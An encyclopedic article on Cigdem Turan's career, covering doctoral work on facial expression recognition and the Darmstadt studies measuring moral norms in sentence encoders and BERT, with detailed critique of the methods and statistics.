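# Cigdem Turan: career and research on moral norms in language models

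## Education, posts and early research on facial expressions

Cigdem Turan is a computer scientist who has worked on facial expression recognition and is best known for research on moral norms in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Turan spent five years researching faces in Hong Kong. Later, at the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt in Germany, Turan, Patrick Schramowski and other colleagues investigated whether a language model absorbs human judgements of right and wrong from its training text without being taught ethics. They set out their main results in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022.

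### Education and posts

According to the page *Dr. Cigdem Turan* on the Darmstadt lab's website, Turan studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bahcesehir University in Istanbul from 2009 to 2013, with a minor in social psychology from 2011. From 2013 to 2018, Turan was a doctoral student in electronic and information engineering at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis, *Facial Image Analysis and Its Applications to Facial Expression Recognition* (2019), Turan thanks Kin-Man Lam as supervisor and Xiangjian He for support during a stay at the University of Technology Sydney.

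Turan joined the machine learning group at TU Darmstadt as a postdoctoral researcher in 2018. The lab's page lists the post as "2018 - now" but is undated, so it does not show whether Turan still holds it. In mid-2024, the most recent paper listed in Turan's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, was a 2023 preprint by Sophie Jentzsch and Turan on gender bias in the language model BERT.

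On the lab's page, Turan lists "facial behavior analysis" as the current research interest, with applications in fields such as cognitive science, and does not mention morality or language models. Turan may have written this soon after arriving in Darmstadt, but the interest in faces continued there. A second bibliographic listing, *Cigdem Turan*, includes a 2021 paper on generating facial expressions for robots.

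### Research on facial expressions

According to Turan's thesis, by 2018 the best programs had recognized more than 98% of the posed expressions in the Extended Cohn-Kanade database (CK+), in which volunteers act out emotions such as anger or surprise. Spontaneous expressions were harder to recognize because their strength, the position of the head and the lighting all vary.

In *Histogram-based Local Descriptors for Facial Expression Recognition (FER)*, Turan and Lam (2018) used the same procedure to test 27 local descriptors, which are methods for turning small patches of an image into numbers, on four databases. Researchers had previously tested their methods on different databases, with different sets of emotions and different ways of preparing the images, so nobody could rank the methods reliably. One of the most widely used descriptors, the local binary pattern, compares a pixel with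 each of its eight neighbours and records a 1 or a 0 for each comparison. The eight digits form a number between 0 and 255, and a count of how often each number occurs in a region describes the texture of the face there.

The two best descriptors overall were local phase quantization (LPQ), which tolerates blur and low resolution, and a variant of the local binary pattern that first passes the image through a bank of filters and requires much more computation. The choice of database affected recognition rates far more than the choice among good descriptors. For six emotions, the highest rate was 95.9% on CK+ and 62.4% on BAUM-2i, a collection of stills from films.

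All such descriptors produce thousands of numbers per face, too many to learn from when a database holds a few hundred images. With Lam and He, Turan developed the Soft Locality Preserving Map, which compresses the description to about ten numbers while keeping faces with the same expression near one another. A parameter controls how tightly the faces cluster, since clusters that fit the training images too closely fail on new faces. When the program labelled each face by its nearest neighbour, the method narrowly beat two close rivals on all four databases (94.8% against 93.8% and 93.5% on CK+). With a different classifier, one of the rivals did better on JAFFE, a database of Japanese women's faces.

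For the last project of the doctorate, Turan moved from studying emotion to studying thought. In *Facial Expressions of Comprehension (FEC)*, which first appeared online in 2019, Turan, Neergaard and Lam (2022) asked whether people's faces show what they understand. Karl David Neergaard was from the university's Department of Chinese and Bilingual Studies, and the experiment's design comes from research on how people process sentences.

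Forty-four volunteers aged 20 to 37, of 16 nationalities, judged 100 general-knowledge statements as true or false. The researchers had written 240 statements and tested their difficulty on online workers. They kept 50 easy statements ("An apple is larger than a grape") and 50 on which people did no better than guessing ("Diet Coke was invented in 1970"), half of each group true and half false. Each statement appeared on the screen in three parts, and participants pressed a key to move on. They then clicked "True" or "False" and saw "correct" or "incorrect". A Kinect v2, a camera that also measures depth, recorded their faces throughout and produced 3,576 usable clips averaging about nine seconds.

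To study reactions to the feedback, the researchers introduced a measure they call event-related intensity, on the model of the brain-wave responses that neuroscientists average after a stimulus. The Kinect reports the strength of 17 facial movements in every frame. Let x(t) be the strength of one movement, such as the closing of an eye, in frame t. Its event-related intensity is

x(t) − (average of x over the frames just before the feedback),

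which the researchers followed for the first 1.5 seconds after the feedback appeared. The subtraction removes whatever the face was already doing. In the thesis, Turan reports a strong effect of the feedback on the upper face in trials without talking: a t value (the size of an effect divided by its statistical uncertainty) of about −12, where anything beyond 2 in either direction usually counts as significant. The lower face as a whole showed no such effect. For most movements the difficulty of the statement made no significant difference either, so people reacted to the word "incorrect" in much the same way after an easy question as after a hard one. These figures come from a linear model. For the journal article Turan and colleagues used generalized additive models, which can also fit curved relationships.

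Turan tested whether a program could tell from the face alone if somebody knew the answer. Turan labelled correct answers to easy true statements as "knowing" and all answers to hard statements as "guessing". The labels are reasonable, since participants got 51% of the hard statements right, which fits guessing. They are also rough, because someone who knew when Dianne Wiest won an Oscar would still count as guessing. The program used LPQ features from the video, extended to capture movement over time, together with the Kinect measurements. Turan scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, where 50% is no better than chance. It reached 65% for separating knowing from guessing, and 81% for separating true from false statements among the easy ones that participants had judged correctly.

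The program reached 81% only on the seconds in which participants gave their answer. While they were still reading, the AUC was 52%. The test used only correct answers, so participants always clicked "True" for true statements and "False" for false ones. If the two words kept the same places on the screen, the program may have detected where people were looking rather than what they thought of the statement. This is consistent with an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Facial Expressions of Sentence Comprehension* (2018), in which Turan, Wang and colleagues obtained their best result on this task, 79%, from the eye region alone, and only 68% from the mouth.

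The result for telling knowing from guessing is weaker, and it changed between the two analyses. In the 2018 paper, the best AUC was 57.5%, and the type of classifier that Turan later used in the thesis scored between 17% and 38%, so it ranked the two groups the wrong way round more often than not. Turan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The thesis analysis, which used slightly more clips and cropped the face differently, scored 63% on the video features from the answering stage. The 65% is tentative because the results differed so much between analyses.

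When Turan plotted the clips by their facial features, they clustered by participant and hardly at all by whether the person knew or was guessing. Turan concluded that these facial movements are more personal than universal, and therefore trained a separate classifier for each participant in both tests. Such a classifier needs earlier recordings of the same person and could not judge a stranger. Turan also considered it a shortcoming that not all the participants were native English speakers, and planned to repeat the experiment with native speakers and to add eye tracking or brain recordings.

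### The collaborators in Darmstadt

Turan moved from research on facial expressions to a group with wider interests, the AIML Lab in Darmstadt. The lab's website lists generative modelling and trustworthy machine learning among its themes and describes close collaboration with cognitive science and robotics. Kristian Kersting heads the lab and belongs to both the computer science department and the university's Centre for Cognitive Science. Constantin Rothkopf, from the Institute of Psychology and the same centre, brought expertise in both fields to a project that later compared programs with people.

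Patrick Schramowski, a computer scientist in Darmstadt, was Turan's closest partner in the research on morality. *Alfie* (Turan, Schramowski and colleagues, 2020), a short paper about a robot that answers moral questions, states that the two contributed equally. The paper also connects Turan's two fields, because the team hoped that the robot would one day gauge a user's reaction from gaze and facial expression, and cited the comprehension experiment as a model.

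Sophie Jentzsch was first author of the 2019 paper that began the group's research on morality, with Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting as co-authors. Turan's name first appears on a follow-up from December 2019, which applied the idea to BERT. Jentzsch was also a co-author of that paper and of the fuller account of 2020. Nico Andersen joined for the main study. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), a later paper on multilingual models, cites that study under the names of Schramowski, Turan, Andersen, Rothkopf and Kersting, in that order.

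### Language models, embeddings and cosine similarity

The group's experiments rely on language models. A language model starts with random internal numbers, and training adjusts them over a very large number of sentences until the model predicts words well. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanked-out words. GPT-2, from OpenAI, learns by predicting the next word. Neither task includes instruction about ethics, but a model can better predict the missing word in "he went to prison because he had ___ a car" if its numbers reflect what people usually write about theft and punishment.

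The model turns words into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a word or a sentence, so that similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings of whole phrases matter here because single words can be misleading. Turan and colleagues give the example of "killing time", which their method scores as positive, and "killing humans", which it scores as negative.

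Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The upper part multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the products. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

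Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that a model had produced these (the values are invented):

- "relax": (4, 3)
- "kill time": (3, 4)
- "harm people": (−4, 3)

Each list has length 5, because 16 + 9 = 25. For "relax" and "kill time", the products are 12 and 12, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the two phrases point in almost the same direction. For "kill time" and "harm people", the products are −12 and 12, which cancel, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in one list would change neither result, because the measure depends only on direction.

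A high cosine similarity shows that people use two expressions in similar ways, but the expressions may still differ in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, yet their embeddings can be close because the words occur in similar sentences. Similarity between an action and the word "good" is likewise hard to interpret on its own, because the action may be just as close to "bad". The Darmstadt researchers therefore relied on contrasts. Their Moral Choice Machine scores an action by whether its question is closer to a "yes" or a "no" answer, and in the main study they looked for a moral direction, a single axis that separates actions people approve of from those they reject.

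## Experiments on text: the Moral Choice Machine

The Darmstadt group's first method for measuring moral norms in text grew out of research on prejudice. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, to word embeddings. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are faster when they have to pair flowers with pleasant things than when they have to pair insects with them. The three researchers replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. For each word w they calculated

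s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words).

In embeddings made from web text, flower names scored higher than insect names, and first names common among European Americans scored higher than those common among African Americans. Both results match what psychologists had found in people. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in *Science* in 2017.

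In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues asked whether text also preserves people's views of what one should and should not do. Turan was not an author of this paper. The researchers took about 20,000 verbs from embeddings trained on Google News and used the formula from the *Science* article to score each against lists of positive and negative words from earlier psychological experiments. They kept the 50 highest-scoring verbs as "Dos" and the 50 lowest as "Don'ts", then scored these 100 again with the Moral Choice Machine, a new method that works on whole sentences.

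The paper also reports results for a few longer answers. For the question "What to put in the toaster?", "bread" had a cosine similarity of 0.62 and "my hamster" 0.39. TU Darmstadt's press release, *Artificial Intelligence develops moral compass from human texts* (2019), presented this as something a robot needs to know. The scores are weaker evidence than that suggests, because people write about bread and toasters together regardless of their moral views. When the group repeated the test a year later with more answers, "a sock" scored 0.42.

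### Turan's part in the 2020 paper

Turan joined the project for its extended version, *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020). The paper added actions with context, such as "kill time" and "kill people", and models retrained on texts from different periods and traditions. According to the contribution statement, Jentzsch, Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting conceived and designed the study. Turan and Schramowski organized the text collections and retrained the models. With Jentzsch, they ran the experiments, did the statistical analysis and wrote the first draft.

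Turan explained the paper's aim in *The moral machine*, an article by Fitzgeorge-Balfour on the publisher's news blog. If AI picks up malicious biases from human text, Turan asked, "shouldn't it be able to learn positive biases like human moral values"? In the same article, Turan compared the method to a map on which words that people often use together lie close to each other. "Kill" and "murder" would be neighbouring cities, with "love" far away. On a map of sentences, "No, you shouldn't" should lie closer to "Should I kill?" than "Yes, you should" does, and the difference between the two distances gives the moral score.

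Good and bad biases reach the model in the same way. Schramowski and colleagues showed this with their own method by asking questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and comparing the answers "Yes, she was" and "Yes, he was". On a scale where positive means female, "nurse" scored 0.724 and "plumber" −0.575. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had argued that prejudice differs from other regularities in language only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it unless people decide what counts as harm. Along these lines, the 2020 paper proposes future work on editing the embeddings to break the link between nurses and women while keeping the one between killing and "no".

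### How the method scores an action

The Moral Choice Machine relies on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program from Google that turns a sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. Google trained it on text from forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia, with some labelled examples. To score an action, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They insert the action into a question, such as "Should I kill time?"
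2. The encoder produces one embedding for the question and one for each of two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. They calculate how much closer the question lies to the "yes" answer than to the "no" answer:

   bias = cos(yes answer, question) − cos(no answer, question).

4. They repeat this with nine other questions and average the ten results.

The moral score is the average over ten questions. Schramowski and colleagues use several questions because the wording can change the answer. For example, an action may be allowed without being recommended. Three of the questions are about permission ("Is it okay to", "May I", "Is it allowed to") and three ask for advice ("Should I", "Shall I", "Is it recommended to"). The other four ask whether the action is desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary. The score therefore mixes morality with manners and prudence,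 and is best read as measuring general social approval.

"Kill time" scored 0.009, so on average its questions lay slightly closer to "yes". "Kill people" scored −0.047, so its questions lay closer to "no". The difference of 0.056 is more than half the full range for actions with context, which ran from −0.061 to 0.036 (for "greet my friend"). "Kill a killer", "kill mosquitos" and plain "kill" scored between "kill time" and "kill people", in descending order. All five use the same verb, so the encoder must have drawn on the words around it.

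For atomic actions, which are verbs without context, the researchers compared the moral scores of the 100 selected verbs with their word-level scores from the first step. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is informative because the two sets of embeddings came from different models trained on different texts. However, the researchers had picked only verbs from the two extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The averages and spreads in the 2019 paper imply that knowing only whether a verb is a "Do" or a "Don't" gives a correlation of about 0.72 with its moral score. The method separates the two groups well, but the 0.73 correlation is hardly any evidence that it ranks verbs correctly within each group.

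The 2020 paper reprints those group averages, but they don't match its individual scores. The individual scores are ten times smaller than in 2019 (0.034 instead of 0.348 for "smile"), yet the average for the "Don'ts" is −0.369, far below the lowest score in the table, −0.076. The score is a sum over the ten questions in the 2019 abstract and a mean in the 2020 abstract, so the authors probably rescaled the individual scores and overlooked the averages. Rescaling does not affect the correlation.

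It is also unclear whether the two groups of verbs differ in morality or only in pleasantness. The five highest-scoring verbs were "smile", "sightsee", "cheer", "celebrate" and "picnic", and "rot" was among the lowest. Picnicking is pleasant and rotting is unpleasant, but neither is a matter of right and wrong. The researchers chose the verbs by their closeness to words such as "rainbow" and "vacation" on one side and "cancer" and "vomit" on the other, and confirmed the choice with a dictionary that rates the emotional tone of words, so a method that detected only pleasantness would have passed the same test.

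### Failures with the original encoder

Schramowski and colleagues reported several failures of their own method. "Eat animal products" had the lowest score of all the actions with context, −0.061, below "kill people". They concluded that the method can rank versions of one action, such as the five kinds of killing, but that its ranking of unrelated actions is questionable. Other scores support this doubt. "Pursue the truth" scored −0.049, and "marry a man" scored −0.047, the same as "kill people". "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" were both among the 25 worst actions.

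Some of the Moral Choice Machine's scores were unreliable. "Torture prisoners" scored 0.003, which the authors call rather neutral, but this put the phrase among the 25 best actions, level with "talk to my husband". "Torture my friend" ranked above "torture people", and "love my parents" ranked last among the things one might love. The authors suggested training the model further on actions that people had already rated.

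They also found that kind words can buy a better score:

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| harm people | −0.058 |
| harm good people | −0.035 |
| harm good and nice people | −0.0261 |
| harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.0213 |
| harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

The last phrase scores slightly higher than "travel to Finland" (0.018). To a human reader, the adjectives make the harm worse if they change anything. One likely reason for the error is that the version of the encoder used in these tests starts by averaging the embeddings of the words in a sentence, so seven pleasant words can outweigh one "harm". The result also fits the suspicion that the score partly measures pleasantness. The researchers also confirmed others' finding that language models often process a statement and its negation in much the same way, which is a problem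 for a method that depends on the difference between "yes, you should" and "no, you should not".

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already provided independent evidence that such scores depend on wording. It extended the word-level test of prejudice to sentences and applied it to seven encoders, including the same version of the Universal Sentence Encoder. One test measured whether men's names were closer to career words, and women's names to family words. The effect size was negligible (0.02) with single words but large (0.83) when the researchers put the same words in bland sentences of the type "This is …". They suspected that the sentence templates were less neutral than they looked, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for sentence encoders. Averaging over ten questions protects the Moral Choice Machine against the quirks of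 any single question, but not against a problem with cosine similarity.

### Retraining on news, books and religious texts

Turan and Schramowski together carried out the part of the study meant to show how moral norms differ between periods and traditions. They took the pretrained Universal Sentence Encoder, this time in its more powerful version, and trained it further on one collection of English text at a time. The main training task was to predict the sentences before and after a given one. They then used each retrained encoder to score 127 actions and ranked them from most to least acceptable.

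The news came from Reuters and the books from the British Library's digitized collection. The last collection combined four religious sources (the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and Buddhist scripture) with the constitutions of 193 countries. The table gives the size of each collection and the rank of five actions, where 1 is the most acceptable. An asterisk means the phrase does not occur in the collection.

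| Collection | Sentences | Become a good parent | Go to church | Divorce my wife | Kill time | Kill people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 1987 | 106,892 | 3 | 94* | 123* | 51 | 107 |
| News 1996–97 | 11,693,568 | 1 | 19 | 115 | 76 | 123 |
| News 2008–09 | 12,058,204 | 9 | 27 | 125 | 1 | 84 |
| Books 1510–1699 | 1,443,643 | 26 | 110 | 47 | 63 | 75 |
| Books 1700–1799 | 3,405,165 | 75 | 73 | 28 | 79 | 98 |
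| Books 1800–1899 | 230,618,836 | 3 | 57 | 123 | 24 | 122 |
| Religious and constitutional | 167,737 | 31 | 11 | 96 | 16 | 67 |

(The paper dates the earliest books to 1510–1600 in some places and to 1510–1699 in others.)

As one would expect, "go to church" ranks higher in the religious and constitutional texts than in the other texts. In the news blog, Turan pointed out that marrying and becoming a good parent were extremely positive in the news from 1987 and 1996–97, but less so by 2008–09, when going to work and school had gained. The ranks partly support this. "Become a good parent" fell from first to ninth place, and "go to work" and "go to school" came second and third in 2008–09. But the only action about marriage in the top five in the earlier news was "marry a rich woman", and the top action in 2008–09 was "kill time", up from 76th. It is hard to see what moral change between the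 late 1990s and 2008 could explain that rise.

Other rankings are even harder to interpret as a record of past morals. In the books from before 1700, "go to church" ranked 110th of 127, while "torture myself" and "torture my friend" ranked second and third. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" ranked 121st. The paper states that all the collections rate "kill people" as extremely negative, but the phrase ranked 67th in the religious and constitutional texts, close to the middle.

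A more basic problem is that many of the ranked phrases never occur in the relevant texts. Schramowski and colleagues marked every phrase whose verb and context do not appear together within two consecutive sentences. Four of the top five actions in the 1987 news are marked, including "smile to my friend" and "help coworkers". The verb "divorce" does not occur in that news, yet "divorce my wife" was ranked 123rd. In the religious and constitutional texts, the second most acceptable action was "travel to Germany", which does not appear in any of them. The paper follows 20 actions through all seven collections, and 9 of them are missing from the 1987 news.

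The authors reply that the scores change whether or not a phrase occurs in the text, and they leave the reasons to future research. This is plausible, since an encoder can learn about a phrase indirectly. A text that never mentions divorce may still affect its score through what it contains about wives, quarrels and separation. But the reply also weakens the historical claim. If retraining changes the scores of phrases that a collection does not contain, then a changed score alone does not show that the collection expresses a different moral view. Part of any score also comes from the modern web text on which Google first trained the encoder, and this part should matter most where the new collection has the least relevant text.

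The paper gives one score per action and collection, with no margin of error, so a drop from first to ninth place could be a trend or noise. Retraining the encoder several times on the same collection would show how much the ranks vary by chance. The collections also differ in genre and size as well as date. Newswire reports, novels and constitutions use verbs such as "marry" and "trust" for different purposes, and the largest collection has over 2,000 times as many sentences as the smallest.

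Later research on newer language models points to a further difficulty. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied how further training changes a model's bias towards social groups. They argue that such training rearranges the whole embedding space, so association scores may differ between two versions of a model because of the rearrangement rather than a change in bias. They instead describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences and compare these descriptions between versions. On two of three benchmarks, this method identified the versions that had become more biased better than association scores did, for all three model families they tested.

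The Moral Choice Machine, which Jeliński and colleagues did not test, compares retrained models by the older type of score, and its results show signs of the problem. After retraining on the religious and constitutional texts, all 127 actions scored above zero, including "be an evil person" at 0.029. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes a shift that raises all scores equally, but it does not help if retraining raises some scores more than others for reasons unrelated to what the texts approve of.

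## Studies with people: how well BERT's moral scores match human judgement

In the experiments on text, the Darmstadt group checked its moral scores only against other numbers derived from text. For the main study, Turan and Nico Andersen designed an experiment to compare the scores with people's answers, and Turan ran and analysed it. By then the group had moved from the Universal Sentence Encoder to BERT and found a simpler way to calculate the scores.

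### First results with BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, ran the Moral Choice Machine on Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further to make its sentence embeddings easier to compare. On the same 50 "Dos" and 50 "Don'ts" as before, the correlation between moral scores and word-level scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They present this as a more accurate picture of moral values, but most of the gain comes from a cleaner separation of the two groups. The reported averages and spreads imply that a verb's group alone has a correlation of about 0.87 with BERT's moral score. As with the older encoder, this leaves little evidence about the ranking within each group.

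The preprint also introduced the moral direction, an axis that placed "kill people" among the worst actions. It also rated "travel to Germany" as something one should not do, but travelling to the United States as acceptable. In a footnote, Schramowski and colleagues suggest that historical material in Wikipedia may be the cause. They had no participants yet, so they could not tell how common such odd ratings were.

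### How the moral direction is found

Schramowski and Turan contributed equally to the main study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. Its method follows earlier research on gender bias, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of paired words such as "he" and "she" and found that the differences pointed mostly along one line. Actions do not come in such pairs, so the Darmstadt group used a set of positive, neutral and negative verbs instead:

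1. They put each verb into the ten question templates of the Moral Choice Machine ("Should I lie?") and average the ten embeddings. Each verb is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers.
2. They run a principal component analysis, which finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out. This line is the first component. The second component is the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on.
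3. They take the first component as the moral direction **m**, a list of numbers with length 1.
4. They score any phrase by projecting its embedding **u** onto that line:

   score = **u** · **m**.

If **m** is (0.8, 0.6), then in the invented two-number embeddings from earlier, "relax" (4, 3) scores 5, "kill time" (3, 4) scores 4.8 and "harm people" (−4, 3) scores −1.4. In the study, the researchers divided all scores by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people", so that phrase scores exactly −1. Principal component analysis does not determine which end of the line is good. Approved actions had negative scores in the 2019 preprint, and the researchers reversed the axis in the later paper.

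The methods text gives the number of verbs as 54, but the supplement gives 64 and lists all 64. Of these, 24 are plainly positive ("smile", "thank"), 24 plainly negative ("murder", "slander"), and the other 16 are a mixture, including "eat", "travel" and "lie". The first component accounts for 25.64% of the variance (the total spread of the points), which the paper calls the majority, although it is about a quarter. This component still stands out more than it does with the Universal Sentence Encoder, where the first two components account for 12.11% and 7.86%.

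### What 263 people answered

Turan put the same 117 yes-or-no questions to two groups. The questions covered 23 atomic actions, 82 actions with context, and 12 actions with "be", "become" or "have", verbs that mean little on their own. The first group was 29 people aged 18 to 35 in Darmstadt, who read each question on a screen and answered with the arrow keys. The second group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers removed 48 of its 282 volunteers, who had failed control questions or given the same answer to most questions.

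The remaining 234 participants lived in ten countries. The plan was to recruit up to 60 people from each of the three most populous countries on every continent, but Mechanical Turk had few workers in some of those countries. Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for 180 participants, and Africa for five.

For each question, the researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes). The correlation with BERT's moral scores was 0.78 in Darmstadt and 0.79 online. The Darmstadt figure means that BERT's scores account for about 61% of the variation in people's scores. BERT's second and third components had practically no correlation with the answers (0.03 and −0.01), which supports the choice of the first. Nearly all the verbs in the questions were also among those that defined the moral direction, so the studies mainly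 test new phrases and provide little evidence about new verbs.

These are some of the 26 examples in the main paper:

| Action | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
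| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's scores separate "killing time" from "killing people" about as clearly as the Darmstadt participants did. Its largest error is "eating meat", which has the same score as "stealing". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a weaker model, also placed eating meat among the 25 worst actions, so using BERT did not fix this error. The two groups of people also disagreed about meat and about guns for self-defence, so there is no single human standard for BERT to match.

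BERT's scores are least informative about things that nearly everyone approves of. Ten of the 26 examples scored 0.8 or 0.9 with the online participants, but BERT's scores for those ten range from −0.6 to 0.8. Much of the overall correlation must therefore come from BERT's scores distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

The researchers also tried to get moral judgements from BERT by having it fill in the blank in sentences such as "Stealing money is a ___ behavior". The most likely word for that sentence was "criminal". For "harming strangers", the most likely words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", after the researchers excluded the uninformative "common". The moral direction gave more sensible results for such phrases. The researchers also tested it on 966 pairs of sentences from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. One pair contrasts shooting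 at a paper target with shooting at a person. BERT's moral score was higher for the morally better sentence in 84.16% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing the verbs by hand

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, without using any information about right and wrong. Because 48 of the 64 verbs came from the two extremes, that direction was always likely to run between them. To find out how much the choice of verbs mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common in English. The correlations with people's answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01, and the first component accounted for only 14% to 15% of the variance.

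Two of the random sets did surprisingly well for sets containing verbs such as "fry" and "import", so approval and disapproval must be fairly prominent in BERT's embeddings. But the third set failed completely, and three sets are too few to tell how often random verbs would fail.

The exact choice of verbs matters much less if all of them are value-laden. When the researchers replaced all the original "Dos" and "Don'ts" with different verbs, the new first component correlated at 0.92 with the old one. So the method depends on people supplying verbs they already know to be good or bad. BERT extends this distinction to phrases, such as separating killing time from killing people. No one gave BERT moral labels, but the researchers used their own moral knowledge to find the axis.

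### Does context change people's judgement?

Turan and colleagues also used the Darmstadt answers to test whether context changes how people judge an action. For each action with context, they calculated the absolute difference between the share of participants who said yes to it and the share who said yes to the verb alone. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to assess whether these differences were greater than zero and reported a highly significant result (T = 2278, Z = −7.114, p < 0.001).

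This test could hardly have failed. A difference without its sign is never below zero, so even a difference that arose because somebody pressed the wrong key counts as evidence for the claim. The reported T confirms the problem. The Wilcoxon test leaves out differences of exactly zero, ranks the others by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If all n of them are positive, the sum takes its largest possible value:

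T = 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2.

For n = 67, n(n + 1) / 2 is 67 × 68 / 2 = 2278, which matches the reported figure. The reported effect size of 1.34 is also wrong, because this measure cannot exceed 1. The usual formula, Z divided by the square root of the number of differences, gives an absolute value of 0.87 for 67 differences, and even that results only from the missing signs.

The individual answers are much better evidence. If all 29 people answered, the score of −0.9 for "kill" means that one or two of them said yes, and the score of 0.3 for "kill time" means that 19 did. At least 17 people must then have said no to "kill" and yes to "kill time", and at most two can have done the reverse, which would almost never happen by chance. The scores for "help" and "help a thief" are even further apart, at 0.7 and −0.7. Context clearly changed people's judgement of these actions. It is harder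 to say how much context matters in general, because the researchers chose contexts to make actions better, worse or neutral. A sounder test would compare each person's answers to the two versions of a question and allow for differences between people and between verbs.

### The method in other languages

Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues, including Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting but not Turan, translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese for *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They looked for a moral direction in XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, and in a separate model for each language. The correlations between the models' moral scores and the answers from Turan's online study were 0.74 to 0.86 for XLM-R and 0.76 to 0.86 for the single-language models.

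All these models had extra training on pairs of sentences, labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Without this training, most of the correlations disappeared. For English, the correlation was −0.30 with XLM-R and −0.13 with the English-only model, although a Chinese model still reached 0.70. This is also relevant to the Darmstadt result, because Sentence-BERT has had similar training. BERT may well have learned about norms by predicting missing words, but in most models the moral direction appeared only after supervised training on sentence pairs, with labels about logic rather than ethics, had changed the embeddings.

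Hämmerl and colleagues looked for errors by scoring film subtitles in two languages and reading the 500 pairs with the largest disagreements in each comparison. Many errors came from single words. The English "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in XLM-R, probably because of "like you". The German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") scored 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. These worst cases do not show how often the method fails, but they resemble the Moral Choice Machine's tendency to score phrases too high when they contain kind words.

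The researchers then used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They had to reword several questions because the models handled negation badly. Even then, no model's pattern of scores matched the average answers from any of the countries they compared. A high correlation on questions like "Should I kill people?" is therefore poor evidence that a model reflects a particular culture. None of Turan's participants came from an Arabic-speaking country or the Czech Republic, so their answers could not show whether a model reflects the culture of Arabic or Czech speakers.

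### Later research on moral judgement in models

BERT's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since current models can answer a moral question directly and give reasons. Researchers still look for moral directions inside these models, but usually for more than one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites the BERT study and examines 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers calculated a direction for each of the questionnaire's five concerns by averaging a model's internal activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

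Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In these, all 35 combinations of model and concern gave an AUC above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. That threshold is low, but the result supports the Darmstadt group's idea more directly than Sentence-BERT could, because these models were not trained on labelled sentence pairs. Yu and colleagues also showed that the directions affect what a model does, which the correlations with BERT could not show. When they added a direction to the model's internal activity while it answered a moral questionnaire, the answers shifted in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 cases.

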